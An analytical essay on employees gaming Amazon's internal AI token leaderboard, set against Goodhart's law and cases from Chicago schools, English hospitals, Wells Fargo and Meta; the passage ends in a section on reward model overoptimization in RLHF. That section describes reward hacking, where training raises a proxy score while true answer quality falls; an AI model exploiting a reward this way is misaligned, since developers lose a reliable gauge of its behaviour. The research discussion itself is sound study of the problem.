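| Ranking (b = 1), padding fairly easy (k = 5) | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Ranking (b = 1), padding very easy (k = 10) | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |

The ranking doubles useful AI use in every case. It also nearly doubles the company's net gain when padding takes a lot of work. At k = 5, the extra computing bill exactly cancels the benefit, and above that the company would do better without a ranking. At k = 10, the score has risen twelvefold, so a manager who saw only the score would think the ranking had been a great success.

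Making the reward smaller does not move the break-even point. The company's net gain is 2.5 + (2.5 − 0.5k)b, and the part in brackets is negative when k is above 5, whatever b is. A less prestigious badge would reduce the loss but not turn it into a profit.

A ranking that helps a company when padding is laborious can therefore hurt it when padding is easy. An employee who had to type every prompt into a chat window would soon get tired of padding. Agents do most of that work, which greatly raises k. A leaderboard that would have been a harmless way to get people to try a chatbot could become expensive once they had MeshClaw. Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether KiroRank passed its break-even point.

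The model's assumption that every unit of useful use is worth 3 probably favors rankings, since some of the company data suggest that the gains flatten out among heavy users. If the second unit were worth only 2, the ranking would stop being worthwhile at k = 3.

Amazon also paid for the tokens, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, so the cost gave employees no personal reason to stop. If the employee in the model had to pay the 0.5 for each unit, padding at k = 10 would fall from 10 to 5, and it would disappear if the reward were 0.5 or less. But useful use would also fall, from 2 to 1.5, and a company that wants its staff to experiment with AI is unlikely to charge them for it.

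## Goodhart's law: its versions and which of them fit Amazon

A reward for high scores and an easy way to inflate them are enough to explain why some employees padded theirs. Goodhart's law adds that the score itself becomes less informative once people chase it. Coverage of Amazon that mentions the law usually quotes the sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Roytburg used it in Fortune, and One Foot Tsunami's *Goodhart's Law in Action* puts it above the news from Amazon with hardly any comment. Charles Goodhart, the British economist the law is named after, did not write that sentence. His own version, from 1975, was about the money supply.

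### Where the law comes from

At the end of the 1960s, Goodhart was the Bank of England's expert on monetary theory. The Bank wanted to know whether it could predict how much money people would hold at a given level of income and interest rates. If so, it could control the money supply through interest rates alone. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls finding a fairly stable relationship for both a narrow definition of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which included deposits that paid interest. The Bank made £M3 its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also used his results to argue for lifting its direct limits on lending, which it did in 1971.

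The relationship for £M3 broke down within a couple of years. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Each of these loans raised £M3, although nobody spent the money. The relationship for M1 held. Goodhart noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

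He turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia. In a later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he gives the wording as any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone using it for control. He adds that he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The borrowers' deposits resemble padded tokens because both raised a statistic without the activity it was supposed to reflect. But the borrowers wanted the interest and had no reason to care about £M3, so the original case involved no gaming of the measure. The Bank had relied on a pattern in its data, and the pattern broke down when the Bank changed the conditions that produced it.

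Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, stated a separate law in the mid-1970s. He thought that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In one of his examples, people distrusted Chicago's vote totals, despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted its census, which had few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

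The popular sentence comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay about the spread of auditing in British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, whose *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) had summarized Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". As an example, Strathern argued that the more universities expect students to get an upper-second degree, the less that grade distinguishes between them. Similarly, if nearly every developer at Amazon uses AI each week, weekly use no longer shows who is keen on it, even if all of that use is genuine.

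### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They sort these effects into four types and note that the types do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

**Regressional.** Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. Suppose a manager asks the ten heaviest token users to train their colleagues. Some are good at working with AI, and others had an agent that kept retrying a failed repair that month. As a group they will probably be better than average, but by less than their token counts suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because every inexact measure contains some error.

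In the **extremal** version, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. The relationship may have been only an approximation, or the extreme values may have a different cause. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than those it was built for. At Meta, Roytburg reports, employees on the "Claudeonomics" leaderboard used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That averages about 700 million tokens for each of the company's roughly 85,000 workers, or some 240 runs of the fifty-step agent in the earlier example. A company that had studied people typing questions into a chat window would have no basis for predicting the value of use on that scale. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making, describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behavior changes sharply as optimization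 increases.

**Causal Goodhart** applies when two quantities rise together without one producing the other, so raising the proxy may not raise the goal. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told Forbes that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. That may be true, but an exceptional engineer might both produce more and find more uses for AI. If so, a company that gave everyone a minimum token quota would raise its token use without getting the same gain in output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because they are more informative, but pushing a model to write longer answers does not improve them.

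**Adversarial.** Other people cause the collapse in pursuit of their own goals. They may act on their own initiative because they know which measure someone else will use. For example, if a customer renews software licenses based on usage, the vendor could set its AI tool to run every time an employee saves a file. The organization may also create the motive itself by attaching a reward to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

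*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of this scheme, objects that the original law does not seem to be about regressional error, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Both criticisms are reasonable. Ordinary measurement error exists whether or not anyone tries to raise the measure, and the vendor and the cobra breeders have little in common except that their goals differ from those of the person using the measure. Still, the scheme is useful for analyzing Amazon's leaderboard because it separates unintended error from deliberate error, and the two have very different effects on a ranking.

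### Why padding does more damage than noise

Suppose that an employee's score is the sum of two parts:

score = value + error

Value is how much useful work the employee does with AI, relative to the company average. It has a variance of 1, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations above average. The error has an average of zero and a variance of s. Value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

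The variance of the scores is then 1 + s, and value accounts for 1 of it. On average, the same share of any given score reflects value:

expected value, given a score of m = m / (1 + s)

If s is 1, a score of 4 predicts a value of 2. If s is 9, the same score predicts a value of only 0.4, and the employee has about a one-in-three chance of being below average.

A score of 4 is rarer when s is 1 than when s is 9, so it is fairer to compare employees of the same rank. An employee at the 99th percentile of scores has an expected value of about 1.6 when s is 1 and 0.7 when s is 9. That is a drop of more than half, but a higher score still always predicts a higher value.

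Noise of this kind is fairly easy to deal with. A manager who knows how large the error is can discount the scores accordingly, which is why *Embedded Agency* recommends that people facing regressional failure "just use Bayes", the standard rule for updating an estimate on evidence. A manager can also average the scores over several weeks. If s is 9 in a single week and the errors are independent, the nine-week average has an error variance of 1, and an average score of 4 predicts 2 again.

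Neither remedy works well against padding. Someone who pads every week will still have an inflated average after nine weeks. The right discount also depends on how much people are padding, which changes with the reward. Most importantly, bad luck with an agent can happen to anyone, but the people who most want a high rank pad the most, so padding moves them to the top.

Take 1,000 employees with s equal to 1, and let 50 of them each add 6 points of padding. Assume that the padders are no better or worse at their jobs than anyone else. The expected values become:

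| Score | Expected value if nobody pads | Expected value if 50 people pad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 2.50 | −0.37 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.01 |

Padding changes little up to a score of 3. Above that, the ranking is badly misleading. About 54 people would score above 3.5, and about 48 of them would be padders. An employee who scores 5 is probably a slightly below-average worker who pads. The scores of the 95 percent who don't pad are as accurate as before, but the 5 percent who do have ruined the top of the ranking, which is the part people look at.

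Real padders may be better than average. In the laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues, the stronger performers bought more false points, and if the same is true of token counts, the table overstates the damage. But the table also assumes that honest errors follow a bell curve, which probably makes token counts look better than they are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and error. Normally distributed error produces only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough, giving the error a thicker tail than the goal, the goal tends to fall as the measure rises among the top scores, even if nobody cheats. At JetBrains, token use varied enormously between weeks with similar numbers of commits. That makes a bell curve hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that the tail is thick enough for the goal to fall.

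### Which type Amazon's case belongs to

The padding at Amazon was mainly adversarial. KiroRank gave employees a reason to want a high count, and some of them raised it in a way that had nothing to do with useful work. This closely matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect, in which people respond to an incentive by manipulating some other cause of the measure, which the person who chose the measure had overlooked or assumed was constant. At Amazon, the overlooked cause was an agent working on tasks nobody needed. When people had to type every request themselves, it would have been reasonable to assume that they made few pointless ones.

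The case is adversarial because employees broke the link between tokens and work. It is also partly causal, because tokens are a by-product of work, and an employee can pad the count without doing any work. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the normal cobra effect as a form of causal failure.

An employee could have climbed the ranking without padding their usage by volunteering for projects that use a lot of tokens, such as rewriting an old program in a new language, and doing them well. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a non-causal cobra effect, since the employee selects high-scoring work instead of manufacturing a score. Every token would serve a real purpose, but these choices would distort who does what at the company. The public accounts describe needless tasks, so they support the manufacturing version. It is unknown whether employees also chose their projects this way.

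Regressional error was certainly present, as it is in any such measure. Extremal failure is plausible because agents use so many tokens, but no one has published the distribution of KiroRank scores.

### Was it a good measure to begin with?

Strathern's sentence implies that the measure was good before it became a target, but token use may never have been a good measure. At JetBrains, token counts were a poor guide to commits even without a target. If Amazon's figures were similar, the leaderboard's rankings were close to noise from the first day, and Goodhart's law would explain little of the failure.

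Amazon partly disagrees. According to Tilo, the October memo says that input metrics such as token usage and tool adoption have correlated well with the outputs that matter, and that Amazon's engineering leaders expect this to continue for some time. The memo's reasons are that the teams that have embraced AI the most are delivering more, and that teams and individuals who are not adopting it are falling behind.

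Both reasons rest on comparing people who use AI a lot with people who barely use it. A token count could separate those groups quite well but still be useless for ranking the heavy users, who are near the top of a leaderboard. The JetBrains result and Amazon's statement can therefore both be true. The statement also suggests that padding did not make the measure useless across the company, because the leaders still found a correlation five months after KiroRank closed. They may have been looking mostly at whole teams, where a few padders would make little difference.

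Goodhart's law requires only that a measure get worse, and even a poor measure can, as the table shows. The evidence of padding makes some decline at Amazon very likely. But nobody has shown that token counts ever measured an individual's work there well, or that they became worthless, so Strathern's wording fits only loosely. Campbell's law fits better. It predicts both pressure to corrupt the number and damage to the work, without assuming that the statistic was good at the start. Employees described pressure and admitted cheating, and Dave Treadwell's remark about costs shows that the damage went beyond a misleading dashboard.

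### Does a target have to be declared?

Since Amazon never approved KiroRank, by its own account, a critic could say that there was no target for the law to apply to.

This objection is weak, because Goodhart's law does not require anyone to declare a target. £M3 was the Bank of England's preferred indicator when Goodhart's relationship broke down in Britain, and the borrowers who inflated it were not trying to meet a target for it. Campbell wrote about how people use a statistic, whatever they call it. A cobra effect needs only an incentive, and badges that colleagues can see are an incentive. The count was in practice a target for the employee who cheated after a critical performance review.

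People Matters, drawing on Business Insider, describes an internal Amazon document about AI adoption that mentions Goodhart's law by name and urges teams to balance measurement with meaningful outcomes. The same document tells them to "Set clear adoption and engagement targets." An adoption target is not a token target, and the document does not show that anyone approved of KiroRank. But it does show that some employees had instructions to set usage targets of some kind, so it isn't surprising that they took a usage ranking seriously.

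The objection is right about blame, though, since there is no public evidence that Amazon's leadership ever told staff to maximize tokens. It also weakens the case for applying Campbell's law, which concerns statistics that people use to make decisions. The evidence that managers used token counts this way consists mostly of what employees believed.

### Could the leaderboard have worked?

If KiroRank was meant to make people aware of AI tools, as the closing announcement said, padding may not have defeated that purpose. An employee who writes a script to send an agent thousands of pointless prompts has certainly become aware of agents, and has probably learned something about automating them. A high count would still have indicated awareness, whether or not the tasks were useful. On this view, the measure worked, but Amazon spent too much to raise awareness.

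Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticized the incentives at Amazon but told Roytburg that most people won't try something new unless they have a reason to. A ranking can give them a reason, and some employees who joined KiroRank for the badges may well have ended up using Kiro for real work.

But an unlimited count is a strange way to measure awareness. People become aware of a tool in their first few uses, so a list of who had tried it would have been enough, and nobody would have had a reason to run up a large total. Ranking people by volume mainly rewarded those who already knew the tool. The stated aim therefore doesn't explain the design well, although the volunteers who built KiroRank may simply have thought a leaderboard would be fun.

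Amazon has not released the numbers needed to judge whether the awareness campaign succeeded. The most useful would be how many developers first used Kiro after joining the ranking, and how many of them were still using it a few months after the ranking closed. If most of them kept using it without badges, the campaign worked despite the padding, but if their use fell back to its earlier level, the ranking mostly increased activity only while it ran.

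### Telling a bad proxy from a corrupted one

A token count may be a poor measure of good work because it always was, or because padding made it so. A single month's figures can't distinguish the two explanations. *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) proposes estimating how closely a measure tracks the organization's true goal before and after people have a reason to raise it. If the link was weak before and stays equally weak, the measure was poor from the start. If the link weakens afterward, people are probably distorting the measure.

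To run this test on KiroRank, Amazon would need a measure of useful work that does not depend on tokens. Senior engineers could judge a random sample of each person's projects without knowing how much AI was used. Amazon would then calculate the correlation between those judgments and token counts separately for the months before the ranking appeared and the months it was running.

A fall in the correlation would not be conclusive, because the technology also changed in the same months. New models use different amounts of text for the same task, and MeshClaw arrived that spring, so token counts probably became more erratic even for employees who weren't inflating them. But only some employees used KiroRank, and the rest had access to the same models and tools. If the correlation fell much further among KiroRank's users than among their colleagues, new technology would be an unlikely explanation.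 The people who chose to join the leaderboard may differ from those who did not, but comparing how each group changed over time would remove the differences that were there from the start.

The shutdown offers a second test. If the ranking caused the padding, the correlation among its former users should have recovered in June. If it did not, either the count was always a bad proxy or people were still padding for another reason, such as a manager's private access to the numbers.

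Amazon could also count agent runs whose results nobody opened, sent or added to a program. The total would prove little, because it would include honest failures and research that leaves no trace. Changes over time would be more revealing, because padding to gain rank should have started with KiroRank and stopped when it went offline, while agents got stuck on difficult bugs both before it existed and after it closed.

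## Gamed targets in other organizations: what studies found

Amazon has not published the data needed for these tests. Researchers or investigators did get records from schools, hospitals and a bank, so more is known about how people there gamed the measures and how often. For the English health service, there is also good evidence on whether the targets helped.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

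In the 1990s, Chicago's public schools gave children a multiple-choice exam in basic skills every year. Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. A new chief executive then attached consequences to the scores. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students reached national norms in reading, and could replace the entire staff if the school did not improve. Children in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year.

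Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had raised scores by cheating, for example by correcting students' answer sheets. They had each child's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000. They relied on two statistical signs of cheating because they did not have the sheets themselves to check for erasures.

One sign was a jump in scores that did not last. Children who have really learned more should keep most of their gain the next year, but children whose teacher changed their answers will fall back. Jacob and Levitt ranked every classroom from 0 to 1 by its average gain and calculated:

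swing = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A classroom in the middle both years gets 0.5. One that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many children in a class giving the same answers to a run of difficult questions near the end of the test, or a class getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

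Suspicious answers and large score swings can each appear innocently, and in ordinary classrooms the two are only weakly related. Among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, however, the share with large swings rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt calculated how many classrooms would have shown both signs if the weak relationship had held there too, and treated the excess as cheating. They estimated that cheating happened in 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

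The district then let them check the method. In spring 2002, it retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. The classrooms they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, about twice the city average, and lost 16.2 of those points on the retest. Classrooms with large gains but normal answer patterns had gained 20.6 points and kept all of them. The method could therefore distinguish good teaching from cheating.

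But when the researchers simulated a teacher who corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, the method caught the cheating only 4 percent of the time. The real share of classrooms with cheating was therefore probably higher than 5 percent.

Cheating rose in low-achieving classrooms after the new policies began, but not in the others. For a classroom well below average, the two policies together raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 1.1 percentage points, equal to the average rate across all classrooms. The threat alone seems to have been enough to cause this, since the district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years, and the rule on moving up a grade had no direct effect on teachers' pay.

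Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who gave the exam to their own students were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Classrooms that combined two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers to cheat, were 65 percent less likely to show signs of cheating.

### Ambulances and hospitals in England

From 2001 the English Department of Health gave each organization in the National Health Service (NHS) a public rating of zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets. Managers of badly rated organizations risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror" and collect evidence that people gamed it.

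One target was for ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance services managed only about 40 percent. Once the target counted toward the star ratings, performance jumped, and by the end of the 2002–03 rating year even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

Some of that improvement was false. Government inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. On a graph of those times, the number of responses should decline unevenly from one minute to the next, but some services had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. Services also disagreed about which calls counted as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls in that category ranged from less than 10 percent to more than 50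 percent.

Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, many brought in extra staff and canceled operations while their performance was being measured. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, which left fewer ambulances free to answer calls.

The worst documented harm occurred at a hospital that met a target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

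In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations had gamed a target. The low figure comes from auditors who found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of the 41 hospital organizations they checked, and the high figure is the ambulance result. Neither is a good estimate for the whole health service, because nobody audited the figures systematically and most of the evidence emerged through separate inquiries.

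Patients' accounts also cast doubt on the official numbers. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had. Some may have misjudged the time, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Evidence that the English targets worked

A target can attract cheating and still do more good than harm. Scotland is a useful comparison for England because it had its own health policy from 1999 and did not threaten managers over waiting times. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England. By that measure, the target system cut the share of people on English waiting lists who had waited more than six months by about 20 percent, and the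 share who had waited more than a year by nearly 60 percent.

In a second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues looked for side effects. Waits for non-emergency treatment fell by 13 days on average, and by 55 days at the 90th percentile. The shortest waits became about a day longer. Hospitals admitted 11 percent more non-emergency patients. They did not treat fewer emergencies, and death rates did not rise.

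Hospitals manipulated their waiting lists to some extent. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the next three months, took about 14 more off the list, and temporarily suspended about 8 more. Some of the removals and suspensions were probably legitimate. Even if none were, admissions would account for nearly two-thirds of the response. But Propper and colleagues could not follow the patients who came off the list, and some of them may have gone without hospital treatment.

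Under the four-hour emergency target, patients' departures bunched up just before the deadline, which looks like gaming. The King's Fund, a British health think tank, cites a 2009 analysis in which 66 percent of patients admitted to a ward left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the limit, compared with 21 percent of all emergency patients. A later study of the target is especially informative because it looked at deaths, which are harder to misreport than waiting times.

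*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) used this bunching to estimate the target's effects. It compared actual waiting times with the smooth curve expected without a deadline to work out which patients had left earlier because of it. Those patients' waits were 19 minutes shorter, and 14 percent fewer of them died within 30 days. The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors admitted more people to wards, apparently in some cases just to end the measured wait, and government payments to hospitals for inpatient care rose by about 5 percent.

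The lower death rate seems to come from shorter waits rather than from extra admissions. The reduction in deaths varied with how ill patients were, which affected how much time they saved, but not with how full the wards were, which affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. The estimate depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff moved ahead of the deadline were otherwise like the rest. Gruber and colleagues checked this against the characteristics in the hospital records, but patients could have differed in unrecorded ways.

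The ambulance services and the emergency departments both had a spike in cases at the time limit. The ambulance spike came from rewriting the times, while much of the emergency department spike came from treating people sooner. A spike therefore shows that people are responding to a deadline, but not whether they are working faster or changing the records.

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) studied all 155 hospital organizations in England and found that performance on the four-hour target improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006. They also looked for gaming and for effort substitution, meaning less effort on things the target does not measure, and found no evidence of either.

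That finding is hard to reconcile with the ambulances waiting outside hospitals. The two kinds of study most likely detect different things. Inspectors can find a hospital that cheats, while a statistical study of 155 organizations may miss tricks that only a few of them use. Bevan, who helped document the gaming, later defended the targets, arguing in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that they brought real improvements in care.

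### Why the waiting-time targets did better

Propper and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three reasons why the waiting-list targets succeeded. Most people, including staff, already agreed that waits were too long. The government announced the targets years ahead and tightened them in steps, from a maximum of 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005, so hospitals had time to reorganize instead of looking for quick fixes. Hospitals also got more money.

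A shorter wait is also valuable in itself. Even a hospital manager who cares only about the star rating will usually have to help someone by getting them treated sooner, whereas an employee can reach the top of a token ranking without helping anyone.

The hospital targets also had an end point. Once every patient was under the limit, a manager had little to gain from pushing further. An end point can discourage improvement, and Bevan and Hood found that ambulance services tended to stop improving once they reached 75 percent. But it also limits how much anyone has reason to fake, whereas on a leaderboard there is always another place to gain or defend.

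### Wells Fargo's sales goals

The American bank Wells Fargo used a measure that was much easier to raise without serving its purpose. According to the Department of Justice, the bank began to focus more on sales volume in 1998, and relied heavily on "cross-selling", or selling existing customers additional financial products. The number of accounts a customer holds is a reasonable sign of a good relationship if the customer chose to open them, because that customer presumably finds the bank useful, but not if the customer never asked for them.

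Wells Fargo admitted that it had pressured staff to meet what a Justice Department official called "unrealistic sales goals" (Reuters, *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to US authorities to resolve account probe*). Between 2002 and 2016, thousands of employees opened millions of accounts without customers' consent or under false pretenses. They often created false records or misused customers' identities (InvestmentNews, *Wells Fargo pays $3 billion to settle federal probes*). The bank earned millions of dollars in fees and interest from the sales, and some customers' credit ratings suffered.

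These figures do not show what share of the bank's employees or accounts was involved, so they cannot be compared directly with Chicago's 4 to 5 percent. Still, the gaming was clearly extensive, and it continued for over a decade even though it involved crimes. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion and admitted to creating false bank records and to identity theft.

Better detection might not have prevented the false accounts at Wells Fargo. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Deferred Prosecution Agreement* states that some senior leaders knew about the improper practices to varying degrees and that the bank failed to deal with them adequately. False accounts counted as sales, so stopping them would have made the bank's results look worse. Padding token use, by contrast, adds to the employer's costs right away.

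### Meta's Claudeonomics

The closest parallel to KiroRank is Claudeonomics, a token leaderboard that Meta employees built and that covered everyone at the company. The Information revealed it on April 6, 2026, about five weeks before the first article on usage padding at Amazon.

The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that the top users could earn titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard", and that some employees left agents running for hours to pad their numbers. Neither Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, nor Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief, made the top 250.

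Employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person accounted for about 281 billion of them, roughly 400 times the average. The Decoder writes that the top user "averaged" that amount, but SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes it as one person's total, which makes more sense. Fortune also reported the overall total, but all of these figures trace back to The Information, so the outlets don't independently confirm each other.

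A person using fifty-step agent runs like the one in the earlier example would have to start more than two every minute, day and night, to reach 281 billion tokens in 30 days. Nobody could read all the results. One engineer might be responsible for a large automated job that serves many people, and much of the text could be cached, so the total doesn't prove padding. But the top of a token ranking can reflect what someone has automated much more than how well they work with AI.

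Claudeonomics went offline two days after the story appeared. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, quotes a notice on the site that attributed the closure to "data from this dashboard" reaching people outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had decided to take it down and that the company had not asked for this. Unlike Dave Treadwell's remarks at Amazon, the official explanation did not mention waste.

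Meta still tracked token use after Claudeonomics ended. Munis notes that the company has a separate, official dashboard for software engineers, much as Amazon has its own token statistics.

### Where Amazon fits

The cases differ in how close the measure is to its purpose, how hard it is to fake, what people stand to gain or lose, and how likely they are to get caught. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

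| Measure | Closeness to purpose | Cost of faking | Stakes | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago test scores | Fairly close | Moderate: someone must alter the answers | School probation, children held back | Low for a few changes, high for many |
| English ambulance times | Close | Low: change a recorded time | Public rating, managers' jobs | Low: no routine audit |
| English four-hour target | Close | Often high: most patients must really move sooner | Public rating, managers' jobs, later fines | Low for small tricks |
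| Wells Fargo sales | Close only if the customer wants the product | Little effort, but criminal | Pressure to meet sales goals | Some leaders knew but did not stop it |
| Meta's Claudeonomics | Distant | Very low | Titles, perhaps reviews | Unknown |
| Amazon's KiroRank | Distant | Very low | Badges, perhaps a manager's opinion | Possible, but no known checks |

Amazon's token count does not closely track what it is meant to measure. A test score can miss much of what a child has learned, but a child who gets more answers right without cheating has usually learned something. Employees can use more tokens without trying to game the count and still have little to show for it, as Uber's experience suggests.

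Amazon and Meta differ most from the older cases in how easy faking is. In Chicago, having to work with two sets of answers seems to have deterred most potential cheats, but with AI agents, padding takes almost no effort. A pointless AI task can also feel like a harmless joke, whereas a teacher who changes a child's answers or a banker who forges a customer's consent knows that this is wrong. For both reasons, the share of serious KiroRank competitors who padded their usage could well have been higher than the 4 to 5 percent of Chicago classrooms where cheating occurred.

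The official stakes at Amazon were the lowest of any case except perhaps Meta's. Chicago's experience suggests that people may game a target even when the stakes are low, since cheating rose there in response to a threat that the district never carried out against an elementary school. Low stakes do seem to limit how far people will go, and few engineers would be likely to commit identity theft for a badge. Low stakes also limit the good a target can do. The ambulance services, for example, largely ignored the eight-minute target until it affected their ratings. KiroRank's rewards probably led some engineers to run a script but were too weak to change how people worked.

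The consequences at Amazon were also milder. The known harm from padding AI usage fell on the company itself, whereas patients in England went blind and Wells Fargo customers paid for accounts they had not asked for.

Gaming should have been easier to detect at Amazon than in any of the older cases. The company measures token use and owns Kiro, so it could probably have adapted Jacob and Levitt's approach of combining two signs. It could have looked for a jump in token use that lasted only as long as the ranking, together with long series of nearly identical requests. A new project could explain the jump, and a scheduled task could explain the repetition, but an employee with both would be worth asking about.

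Bevan and Hood recommend regular audits of performance data and some uncertainty about how and when performance is measured. That would have taken more work than closing KiroRank, a ranking that Amazon says it never approved. KiroRank was closed little more than two weeks after the padding became public. At Wells Fargo, where false accounts counted as sales, the practice lasted about 14 years.

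## What happens when AI training pushes a reward score too far

Optimization pressure is how hard people, or a training process, push to raise a score. With AI models, researchers can increase this pressure in small steps and check at each step what happens to the real goal, which none of these organizations could do. As the pressure increases, the true quality of a model's answers often improves at first and then declines, even though the score keeps rising.

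### How a model learns from people's preferences

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers often train language models on people's choices. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they grade answers with numbers.
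2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that agrees with those choices.
3. The main model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training process adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formula that links scores to choices in the second step:

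chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73 percent if A scores one point higher and 95 percent if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

The score is a proxy for what people would prefer. It is most reliable for answers like the ones people compared. As the main model changes in the third step, it starts to write answers that nobody has compared.

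*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested the effect by having people judge summaries. Light training against the reward model improved the main model's summaries, but further training made them worse. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Measuring the whole curve takes a huge number of human judgments. For their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The researchers used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized answers against a smaller model's score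 and tracked the gold score as they went.

They did this both with the reinforcement learning described above and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the main model unchanged, has it write n answers, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimization pressure.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Larger reward models led to higher gold-score peaks and slower declines. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger main model started with better answers and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller model's.

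### The formula for the curve

The researchers measured that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer has a ratio, which is how many times likelier the new model is to give it than the old one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically.

For best-of-n sampling the distance depends only on n:

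KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that the real figure is very slightly smaller, because a model can give the same answer twice.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The gold score then closely follows:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

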